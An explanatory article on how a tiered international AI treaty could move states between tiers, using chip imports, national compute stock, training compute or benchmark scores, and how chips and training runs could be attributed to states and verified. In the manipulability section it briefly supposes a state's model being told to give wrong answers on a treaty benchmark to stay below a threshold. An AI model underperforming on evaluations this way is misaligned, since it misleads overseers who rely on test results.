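# Input-based and capability-based indicators for reclassifying states in an AI treaty

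## What it means to reclassify a state by an indicator

A tiered treaty divides its member states into classes, called tiers, and gives every state in a tier the same duties. In a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), states with little capacity to build powerful systems might owe only a yearly report, while states with a great deal of capacity would admit inspectors and ask permission before their companies trained large models. Because AI capacity changes quickly, the treaty also needs a rule for moving states between tiers. One such rule uses a measurable quantity, called the indicator, and a set value of that quantity, called the threshold. Together, the indicator and threshold make a trigger. When a state's indicator value crosses the threshold, the state moves to another tier and takes on that tier's duties.

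In an invented example, a treaty has two tiers and moves a state to the stricter one once there are 100,000 advanced AI chips on its territory. Norland has 80,000, and then a company opens a data centre there with 30,000 more. Norland must now open its large data centres to inspectors and notify the treaty's secretariat before any Norlandish firm trains a big model. Nobody had to prove that Norland meant harm or that any model there was dangerous, which spares governments two questions they would struggle to agree on. But the chip count is useful only so far as it tracks the danger that the treaty exists to control.

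### Where the thresholds are now

No AI treaty has tiers of this kind today. Researchers have drafted treaties with many thresholds, but these apply to training runs (the computations that fit a model's parameters, its internal numbers, to data), to the resulting models, or to the facilities that house the chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them regulate any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Some add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third, above which nobody may. These thresholds sort models rather than states into tiers, so the same rules apply to a state with one model above a threshold and a state with fifty.

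*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* applies its limits on training runs and chip clusters to "each Party" alike. This model text comes from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The draft denies non-parties access to AI chips and reserves seats on its governing council for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but neither distinction depends on a measurement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise gives the United States and China the first council seats and a special role in verification, selecting them by name rather than by a measurement.

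*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closest to sorting states into classes. Belfield sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation of AI. This would create two classes of states with different rights, based on how they regulate AI and not on how much computing power they have.

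Domestic rules follow the pattern of the drafts. The EU AI Act, for instance, classifies models by their training computation. The AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025 that the US government dropped that May, placed countries in groups, but it listed them by name and governed only US export licences.

No agreement between governments up to the end of November 2026 changes this picture. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on the subject, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification,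 by the European Union. Article 1(2) of the convention, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires each party to grade its measures by the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts. The measures required therefore depend on what an AI system might do to people, and the duty to grade them is the same for every party.

Newer texts deal with cooperation and supply chains. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation and orderly development, and does not mention classes of members. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology,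 according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Ten days later, a UN committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and the United States and the European Union were among those that objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

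Anything stricter faces political resistance. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Two days later, states meeting in Geneva extended their talks on autonomous weapons by two years without promising binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Predictions of how a trigger for reclassifying states would work therefore have to rely on drafts, domestic law, export controls, research on measurement and older arms control.

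### From chips to capability

The natural candidates for an indicator measure four successive stages of the same production process: a state's chip imports, its national compute stock, the largest training run on its territory, and the benchmark performance of its best model.

The chain begins with the chips. Very few companies can make the advanced ones. Belfield counts only one to three firms at many steps of the supply chain, against six to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Most states therefore buy their chips abroad, and their imports over a year show how fast they are adding capacity. What they accumulate is the compute stock, the total processing capacity of the AI chips attributed to a state at a given date. The bookkeeping is that of any stock and flow:

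stock at year's end = stock at the start + imports + domestic production − exports − chips retired

A bare count of chips would treat an old model and a new one as equals. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents, one unit being the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft puts that capacity at 990 trillion floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed comes in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. That total is the run's training compute. (The drafters of the Norland treaty, had they been careful, would have written "100,000 H100-equivalents".)

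Stock and training run are connected by a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually achieved × duration

Suppose Norland used all of its 110,000 H100-equivalents for one ninety-day run and achieved half of their rated speed. The run would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twenty times the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This is close to the most Norland could do at home in three months, not an estimate of what it actually does. The chips may belong to a dozen firms that never pool them, and many may be used to answer users' questions, which counts as inference compute, the operations used to run a trained model.

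The chain ends with a model, and people test it to find out what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A state's best score on a benchmark would be a capability indicator, because it measures what the state's AI can do. Imports, stock and the largest run are input indicators, because they measure the resources that go into building or running AI. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, and governments worry mostly about the states on or near it.

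The choice of indicator matters because each link in the chain only loosely determines the next, so the four indicators can put states in different orders. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, rises as methods improve. Scher and colleagues therefore expect a training run at their proposed limit to produce a more capable model, potentially a much more capable one, by the time any agreement takes effect. A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by spending more inference compute on each question, which leaves the record of its training unchanged. A state can also skip most of the chain by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may copy and run, or by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. In both cases someone else, perhaps in another country,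 has paid for most of the training compute.

### Four tests for an indicator

The first test of an indicator is whether outsiders can verify it without taking the state's word for it. Inspectors can count the servers in a data centre that Norland has declared, but they would miss any in a warehouse they don't know about.

Manipulability is how easily a state can change an indicator's value without changing its real capacity. For example, Norland might tell its best model to give wrong answers on the treaty's benchmark to keep its score below the threshold. Even perfect verification would not prevent this, because inspectors would accurately record a score that understates the model's ability.

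Lag is the time between a real change in a state's AI capacity and the moment the indicator shows it, and it is negative when the indicator moves first. If Norland's chips clear customs in March and the model trained on them is ready in December, a trigger on imports fires nine months before the new capability exists. Benchmarks tend to show a change late. Belfield prefers compute as a basis for regulation because "we often learn of AI capabilities only after the system is trained", and sometimes only after release. A treaty that relied on test results alone would often move a state to the stricter tier only after the model that the tier's duties were meant to govern was already running.

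The last test is closeness to risk, meaning how well the indicator's ranking of states matches their ranking by potential for harm. For example, two states may each hold 110,000 H100-equivalents, but one uses them for weather forecasts and web search, and the other for a system that breaks into foreign power grids. This test is harder to apply than the others because it requires agreement on what counts as harm, and there is little. Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes governments as divided over what makes AI dangerous, with the widest gap between developed and developing countries. Drafters of safety treaties mostly have two dangers in mind, malicious use (cyberattacks, or help with biological and other weapons) and AI systems that escape human control. Here, "risk" means those two dangers. A government more worried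 about surveillance, or about dependence on foreign technology, might rank the same states differently.

These tests conflict, and the chain shows fairly plainly why. Chip imports happen early and leave customs records, but a shipment doesn't reveal what the chips will be used for. A benchmark score is a much closer measure of what people fear, but it comes late, from a test that the state being examined has every reason to influence.

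### Two ways to be wrong, and two ways to draw the line

Any trigger will misplace some states. A false positive moves a harmless state into a stricter tier, as when Norland enters the strict tier because of chips that render films. A false negative misses a dangerous state, such as a neighbour with 40,000 chips, well under the threshold, that adapts an open-weight model for attacks on banks. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and only a better indicator can reduce both.

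Which error is worse depends on how bad one thinks the worst case is. Scher and colleagues argue for setting limits low, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. They take a 10 per cent chance of human extinction seriously, and someone who does so would accept almost any number of false positives to reduce it. Belfield wants oversight in proportion to risk, so that low-risk training runs are not delayed unnecessarily. Both were writing about training runs. False positives probably do more harm when they misclassify a country than when they misclassify a company, because a government that must admit foreign inspectors for no good reason can refuse them, or leave the treaty and put its chips beyond monitoring.

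Capability tests also err more in one direction than the other. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by Righetti, a researcher on AI evaluation, that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is much less than helping an amateur build a weapon. On that view, a benchmark trigger would err mostly through false positives. But this assumes that the state tests its model honestly. If the state hides the model's abilities, the result is a false negative.

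The threshold for reclassifying a state can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed figure, such as 100,000 H100-equivalents or 10²⁵ FLOP, which states know in advance and can plan around. A relative threshold is set by its distance from the current frontier, for example one tenth of the largest known training run. If that run grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and a state whose largest run was 3 × 10²⁵ drops back into the lighter tier even though its model has not changed. Relative thresholds suit a treaty that aims to watch the leaders, but they are much less suited to one that aims to contain a particular danger, because a model that can help build a weapon keeps that ability when a rival trains a better one.

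Most drafters choose a fixed threshold and provide for its revision, but they disagree on whether it should rise or fall. Belfield describes a threshold that rises over time so that it continues to cover only a handful of frontier systems, which in effect makes it a relative threshold adjusted by hand. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review provide for revision because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. That calls for lowering the threshold to try to keep the danger constant. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the head of the treaty's agency could change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. A similar power over a trigger for states would let an official move a country into a stricter tier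 overnight, even if nothing in the country had changed.

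## Deciding which state a chip, a training run or a model belongs to

Norland entered the strict tier because a company opened a data centre there with 30,000 more chips. Suppose the company is from Sudland and rents all 30,000 over the internet to a developer in Estmark, which trains its models on them without sending anyone to Norland. Norland provides the land and the electricity. It isn't obvious that Norland, rather than Sudland or Estmark, should now admit inspectors and notify the secretariat. The treaty needs an attribution rule, which assigns each chip, training run and model to a state, before any of the four indicators can be calculated.

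Drafters can choose among four main rules. A territorial rule assigns a chip to the state where it is located. An ownership rule assigns it by the nationality of the company that owns it, and a user rule by the nationality of whoever computes on it. A developer rule assigns a training run or a model to the state where the developer has its headquarters. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study of nine large cloud providers from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, also considers territory and ownership, along with the nationality of the firm that sold the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a single chip maker powers almost all of this infrastructure. A rule based on the seller would therefore assign nearly all of the chips to one country.

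### Who moves up in practice

Many of the known cases are in Southeast Asia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region to Chinese firms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Some Chinese companies own data centres abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that Alibaba Cloud has six in Malaysia.

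One tenant's chips can be enough to change a host country's classification. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a projection that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Colossus, the supercomputer of the US company xAI, ran 200,000 chips on about 300 megawatts. At that ratio, 628 megawatts would power about 420,000 chips. Even if half of the capacity went to other kinds of computing, the rest would power about twice the 100,000 chips that changed Norland's classification.

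In the Gulf, the foreign partner is often American. According to CSIS, the United Arab Emirates spent months negotiating deals such as the partnership between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

Some laboratories are based in a different country from their parent company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, for example, while its parent, Alphabet, has its headquarters in California. A treaty that relies on headquarters therefore has to specify whether the laboratory's count or those of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

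Europe's shared supercomputers each have several owners. LUMI is in Finland, but the EU and a group of European states paid for it and share its computing time. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that one has to read such a machine's access rules to find out who can use it, because its peak speed doesn't show this.

The table shows which state each rule would move towards a stricter tier. The user or location in the Alibaba, Microsoft, DeepMind and LUMI rows is plausible but assumed.

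| Case | Territory | Owner | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech renting in Indonesia | Indonesia | Home state of the data centre's owner | China | China |
| Tencent renting from a Japanese provider | State where the provider keeps the chips | Japan | China | China |
| Chinese firm renting Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia | Malaysia | Singapore | China | China |
| Malaysian developer renting from Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia | Malaysia | China | Malaysia | Malaysia |
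| G42 renting a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi | UAE | United States | UAE | UAE |
| Google DeepMind training on Alphabet's chips in a third country | The third country | United States | UK, or United States by ultimate parent | UK, or United States by ultimate parent |
| Danish laboratory training on LUMI | Finland | The EU and the states that paid | Denmark | Denmark |

The last two columns agree because every row concerns training, but they can differ once a model is finished. For example, when a Brazilian bank runs an American company's model on rented chips, the user is Brazilian and the developer is American.

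LUMI would be easier to assign if the EU joined the treaty as a single party, as it has done with the Council of Europe's convention. But then LUMI, which is in Finland, could help move other member states, such as Malta, into a stricter tier.

A territorial rule is particularly hard to apply to training runs, because a single run can take place in more than one place. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if growth continued, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they think companies may respond by spreading a run over several sites. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP were divided evenly among four countries, each would be assigned 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none would be reclassified under a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

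### What location and ownership leave out

Pilz and colleagues count supercomputers by location, which puts about three quarters of the capacity they found in the United States. They warn that location does not necessarily determine who uses a supercomputer, since customers can reach many of them through the cloud. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that foreign data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, UA.News reports. If that is right, counting capacity by user instead of location would raise China's total by almost a third in 2026 (24 ÷ 76) and by 45 per cent a year later (31 ÷ 69). About three quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, and the host states' totals would fall accordingly.

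Ownership is not a much better guide to access. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under five- to seven-year contracts. During that time, they decide what the chips compute, even though they don't own them.

The owner and the host still have some power. Cloud companies generally say that they don't monitor what their customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so, and that US law lets the government collect intelligence from American providers about foreigners abroad. A host state can send inspectors or cut off a data centre's electricity. It can also demand records. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Governments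 that want more independence can buy "sovereign" computing packages from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often change the form of a country's dependence on its suppliers.

Of the rules for chips, a user rule probably follows risk most closely, because the tenant chooses which model to train and what to do with it. It is also the hardest to verify, because a tenant is easier to hide than a building. Tan lists several ways a tenant can hide, including shell companies, connections that disguise the user's location, and workloads split among data centres so that nobody sees the total.

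### How US law treats rented chips

The United States has the most developed law on this question, and until November 2026 that law depended on where the hardware went. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited guidance for cloud computing. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, even chips inside the United States.

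Congress has been trying to change this since 2024, when a first Remote Access Security Act stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It would let BIS license remote access as it licenses exports. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item that is physically somewhere else. The bill leaves BIS to decide which countries and chips to cover. It had still not become law in mid-November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026).

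BIS then acted without it, releasing an interim rule on 16 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a company from China, or from another country on a US list of restricted destinations, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The threshold is low, equal to roughly 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA, or 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

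Several parts of the rule address the evasions Tan describes. BIS adds up the capacity a customer gets from "linked" data centres, meaning those that share workloads, and counts access through intermediaries. If a data centre takes on a Chinese tenant years after the chips arrived, the change of use itself needs a licence. If a data centre cannot or will not name its customers, the supplier has a warning sign to resolve before shipping anything. The rule also covers computing power used to train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a run by a Malaysian firm can count as Chinese if the finished model goes to China.

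The same document also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher there. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, can therefore fall under US controls because of its location or because of who rents it. Having a US owner can exempt the chip from the location rule, but not from controls based on who rents it.

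It is uncertain how long the arrangement will last. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, because the bureau had supported the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a new statute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were considering a permanent ban on China's remote access to the most advanced chips as part of the annual defence bill. The interim rule works through exports, so it seems to leave rentals inside the United States to Congress. VOA reports that China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of interfering in its trade with other countries.

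The rule is also limited as a model for a treaty, because BIS only has to establish whether a customer belongs to one of a short list of countries. A treaty with a user rule would have to assign every large customer in the world to a state, in a way the other parties accept.

### What each rule rewards

Under a territorial rule, a state near the threshold gains by putting its next data centre abroad. If Estmark has 95,000 chips at home, its companies can place another 50,000 in Norland, and Norland takes on the duties. Companies already go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, as CSIS observes, so many would do this readily. A host might start to charge for its remaining capacity under the threshold, or turn data centres away. The Diffusion Rule addressed this problem by considering both where a company was headquartered and where its chips were located, and by limiting where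 firms could place their chips.

Companies could evade an ownership rule through paperwork. Estmark's companies, for example, could sell their chips to a firm in a lower-tier state and lease them back the same day. The United States faced a similar problem in September 2025, when it extended its trade blacklist to any subsidiary at least 50 per cent owned by a listed company. A trade lawyer predicted in Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* that firms would restructure to escape the rule and that the "game of whack-a-mole" would continue. Within weeks, the government suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*, 2025).

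A rule based on who uses a data centre encourages tenants to divide their computing among several centres. An older US provision, still in force, applies to a data centre's "primary" remote user, the one with more than half of its computing power. A company that rents 40 per cent of each of three equal centres has more capacity than any one of them contains, but it is not the primary user of any. Counting linked centres together helps only where regulators can show that they are linked.

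The obvious way to get around a developer rule is to put the headquarters, or a new affiliate, in a lower-tier state. The rule also cannot be applied until somebody trains a model, and it does not cover a state that runs another country's open-weight model within its own borders.

### Counting twice, or counting by control

One reply is to count a chip for both the state where it is located and the state whose company uses it. Estmark would then gain nothing by building in Norland. National totals would add up to more than the number of chips in the world, but this would be a problem only if the threshold were a share of world capacity rather than an absolute number such as 100,000 chips.

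The stronger objection is that double counting produces false positives among host states. Malaysia would move up a tier because it hosts chips that ByteDance uses, even if Malaysian firms did little with AI. Drafters could require the host to admit inspectors to the data center and the user's home state to supervise the training. Each duty would then fall to a government able to perform it, but states in the same tier would no longer all have the same duties.

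Domestic law already combines criteria in this way. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of sovereignty for computing infrastructure, each with its own requirements for location and European ownership, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*.

The alternative is to assign chips to the state that controls them, meaning the one that could decide what they compute or stop them. This is closer to what governments care about, but more than one state often qualifies. In the Abu Dhabi example, the Emirates could cut the power, the United States could give orders to Microsoft, and G42 chose what to train. A treaty would have to rank these kinds of control or divide the chips among the states that have them, and either method would require access to contracts that companies prefer to keep private.

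Covering only large tenants would reduce the work. Tan suggests something similar for US controls, with audits of customers above a set amount of computing power and licence reviews only for clusters big enough to train frontier models. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would probably fall below a threshold set at that size, since Tan thinks they are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one.

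## National compute stock

Once a treaty has settled which state each chip belongs to, a state's compute stock is a weighted count of its chips. For each type of chip, an inspector multiplies the number held by the speed of that type relative to an H100, and then adds up the results:

compute stock = Σ nᵢ × (pᵢ ÷ p_H100)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i, pᵢ is the speed of each, and p_H100 is the speed of an H100. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI hardware, Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

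### Why the same chips can give different totals

A chip works faster when it stores numbers less precisely. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but some older chips have no fast 8-bit mode. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits and uses the 16-bit speed for those without that mode. Pilz and colleagues follow a similar rule for their national totals but compare the world's leading supercomputers at 16 bits. They warn that the H100-equivalent is not a standardised unit.

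Suppose the treaty's threshold is 100,000 H100-equivalents and Sudland holds 80,000 H100s, 70,000 H20s (a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China) and 120,000 V100s (an older Nvidia chip, common around 2020). An H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed. A V100 has about an eighth of the H100's speed when both run at 16 bits, but only a sixteenth if its 16-bit speed is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed.

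| Chip | Number held | 8-bit rule | 16-bit rule | 8-bit rule, each H20 counted as an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| H20 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| V100 | 120,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Total | 270,000 | 97,500 | 105,000 | 157,500 |

Sudland stays in the lighter tier under the 8-bit rule but moves to the stricter one under the 16-bit rule. The last column is for a treaty concerned with inference. Inference often depends less on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The H20 has high bandwidth, and Pilz and colleagues note that it performs about as well as the H100 on some inference workloads. They recommend measuring training capacity in FLOP per second and inference capacity in bytes per second.

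If officials estimate the stock from purchase records, they also have to assume how quickly chips fail or go out of use. Suppose Sudland starts with 105,000 H100-equivalents and buys nothing for a year. A scrapping rate of 4 per cent would leave it with 100,800, and a rate of 5 per cent with 99,750, just under the threshold.

The choice of precision also changes comparisons based on real data. The Chinese supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues found have a combined 16-bit speed of 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Dividing this by the H100's 990 trillion gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, but the paper's own rule gives 110,000. The American total changes much less, from about 920,000 to 850,000. The United States is therefore ahead by a factor of 4.8 at 16 bits and 7.7 under the paper's rule. A treaty could define compute at a single precision, but any choice would favour somebody. Counting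 everything at 16 bits, for example, would ignore the extra speed of newer chips just as developers seem to be moving to 8-bit training.

All these totals use the maker's advertised speed, which may be hard to reach in practice. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment that AMD's MI300X has a higher rated speed than the H100 but is less useful for large-scale training because of its software. They think Chinese chips may fall short for the same reason.

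### What is known about national stocks

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so researchers start from sales, which they estimate from company accounts and analysts' reports. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the total at 17.1 million, with annual growth of 3.3 times since 2022.

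The next step is to find the owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the big cloud companies, and checks the result against what each company says it spends on equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. (These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the world total.)

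Public research can name the owner of about 78 per cent of the world's stock, but Epoch's survey of large data centres, which used permits, company documents and satellite images, located only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. More effort would locate more chips, because the survey did not attempt to cover smaller sites. A treaty that assigns chips by territory would still start with much less information than one that assigns them by ownership.

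Published estimates of national compute shares use different measures. Pilz and colleagues added up the speed of the supercomputers they could find. A newer dataset on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips ended up. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) measures the power capacity of AI data centres and projects it to 2030 from companies' disclosed plans.

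| Quantity | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of known supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips supplied since 2022, by destination | published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, in H100-equivalents | published 2026 | at least 71% (five companies) | 5.5%, excluding smuggled chips |
| Power capacity of AI data centres, including plans | 2030 | 73% | 5% |

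The American share hardly varies, but the highest figure for China is three times the lowest, partly because coverage is patchy. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, including 43 per cent of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's, and they warn that adding a single system could change the distribution significantly. Actual national stocks are probably five to ten times what they counted. The European Union has 50,000 H100-equivalents in their data, half the threshold in the Sudland example, but at that ratio its true stock would be 250,000 to 500,000.

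China's share also depends on the unit. Its 1.1 million H100-equivalents are 5.5 per cent of the total, but Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's ownership data to put its share at about 11 per cent in gigawatts. The two figures may come from different versions of the data, but a gap this large suggests that the chips China can buy or make deliver less computation per watt. The 5.5 per cent figure also leaves out smuggled chips. If Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is right, counting them would raise China's share to about 9 per cent, close to the customs-based figure.

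The projection for 2030 probably reflects how much companies disclose as well as how much they build. Xie and colleagues found plans that would give China 2.5 of 48.5 gigawatts. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of a similar chart of planned clusters because it had too little information. It treats even the figures for existing Chinese clusters as lower bounds. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031.

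This uncertainty would matter little for the United States or China. China would narrowly exceed a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents even on the 110,000 that Pilz and colleagues found, and allowing for the systems they missed would raise that figure to at least 550,000. The uncertainty matters most for states with medium-sized stocks, where a fivefold error could change a state's tier.

### Checking a state's declaration

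Verification would probably begin with each state declaring its data centres and chips. Inspectors would then visit the sites and count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under a treaty's control this way. They consider declared sites manageable, since inspectors can examine the chips and, as a last resort, have the whole site shut down. Finding data centres and chips that a state has not declared is much harder.

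*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that EU, US and UK policies have all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Governments could now use cloud companies' billing records as one check, because these already show which chips customers used and for how long. But each company's records cover only its own services and omit the chips that other firms run for themselves.

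Most of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a chip registry. The registry would record every new chip at the factory and track it through testing, packaging and installation. A state's stock would be the sum of the chips registered at its sites. Chips sold before the registry opened would be missing, but rapid growth would soon make them a minority. If the world's stock kept growing by 3.3 times a year and no chips were retired, 70 per cent of it would be registered after one year and 91 per cent after two.

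Location verification tests whether a chip is at the location recorded in a registry. In one method, a server at a known place sends a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip registered in Norland has not gone to another continent, but it often could not show which side of a border the chip is on. The method works only if the chip is online and nobody has copied its secret key.

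Production records provide a check on the world total. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts chip volumes into the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make them, and compares the result with world supply. Inspectors would have few companies to audit, because only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. Subtracting all declared stocks from world production would show how many chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is only 5 per cent of the world's stock, but ten times the threshold in the example.

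### How small a site outsiders can find

Satellite images can reveal data centres that appear in no declaration or registry. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide them. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers distinguish it from most buildings that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites are harder to identify because one with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

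The figure of 10 megawatts is based on a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

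The two researchers cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

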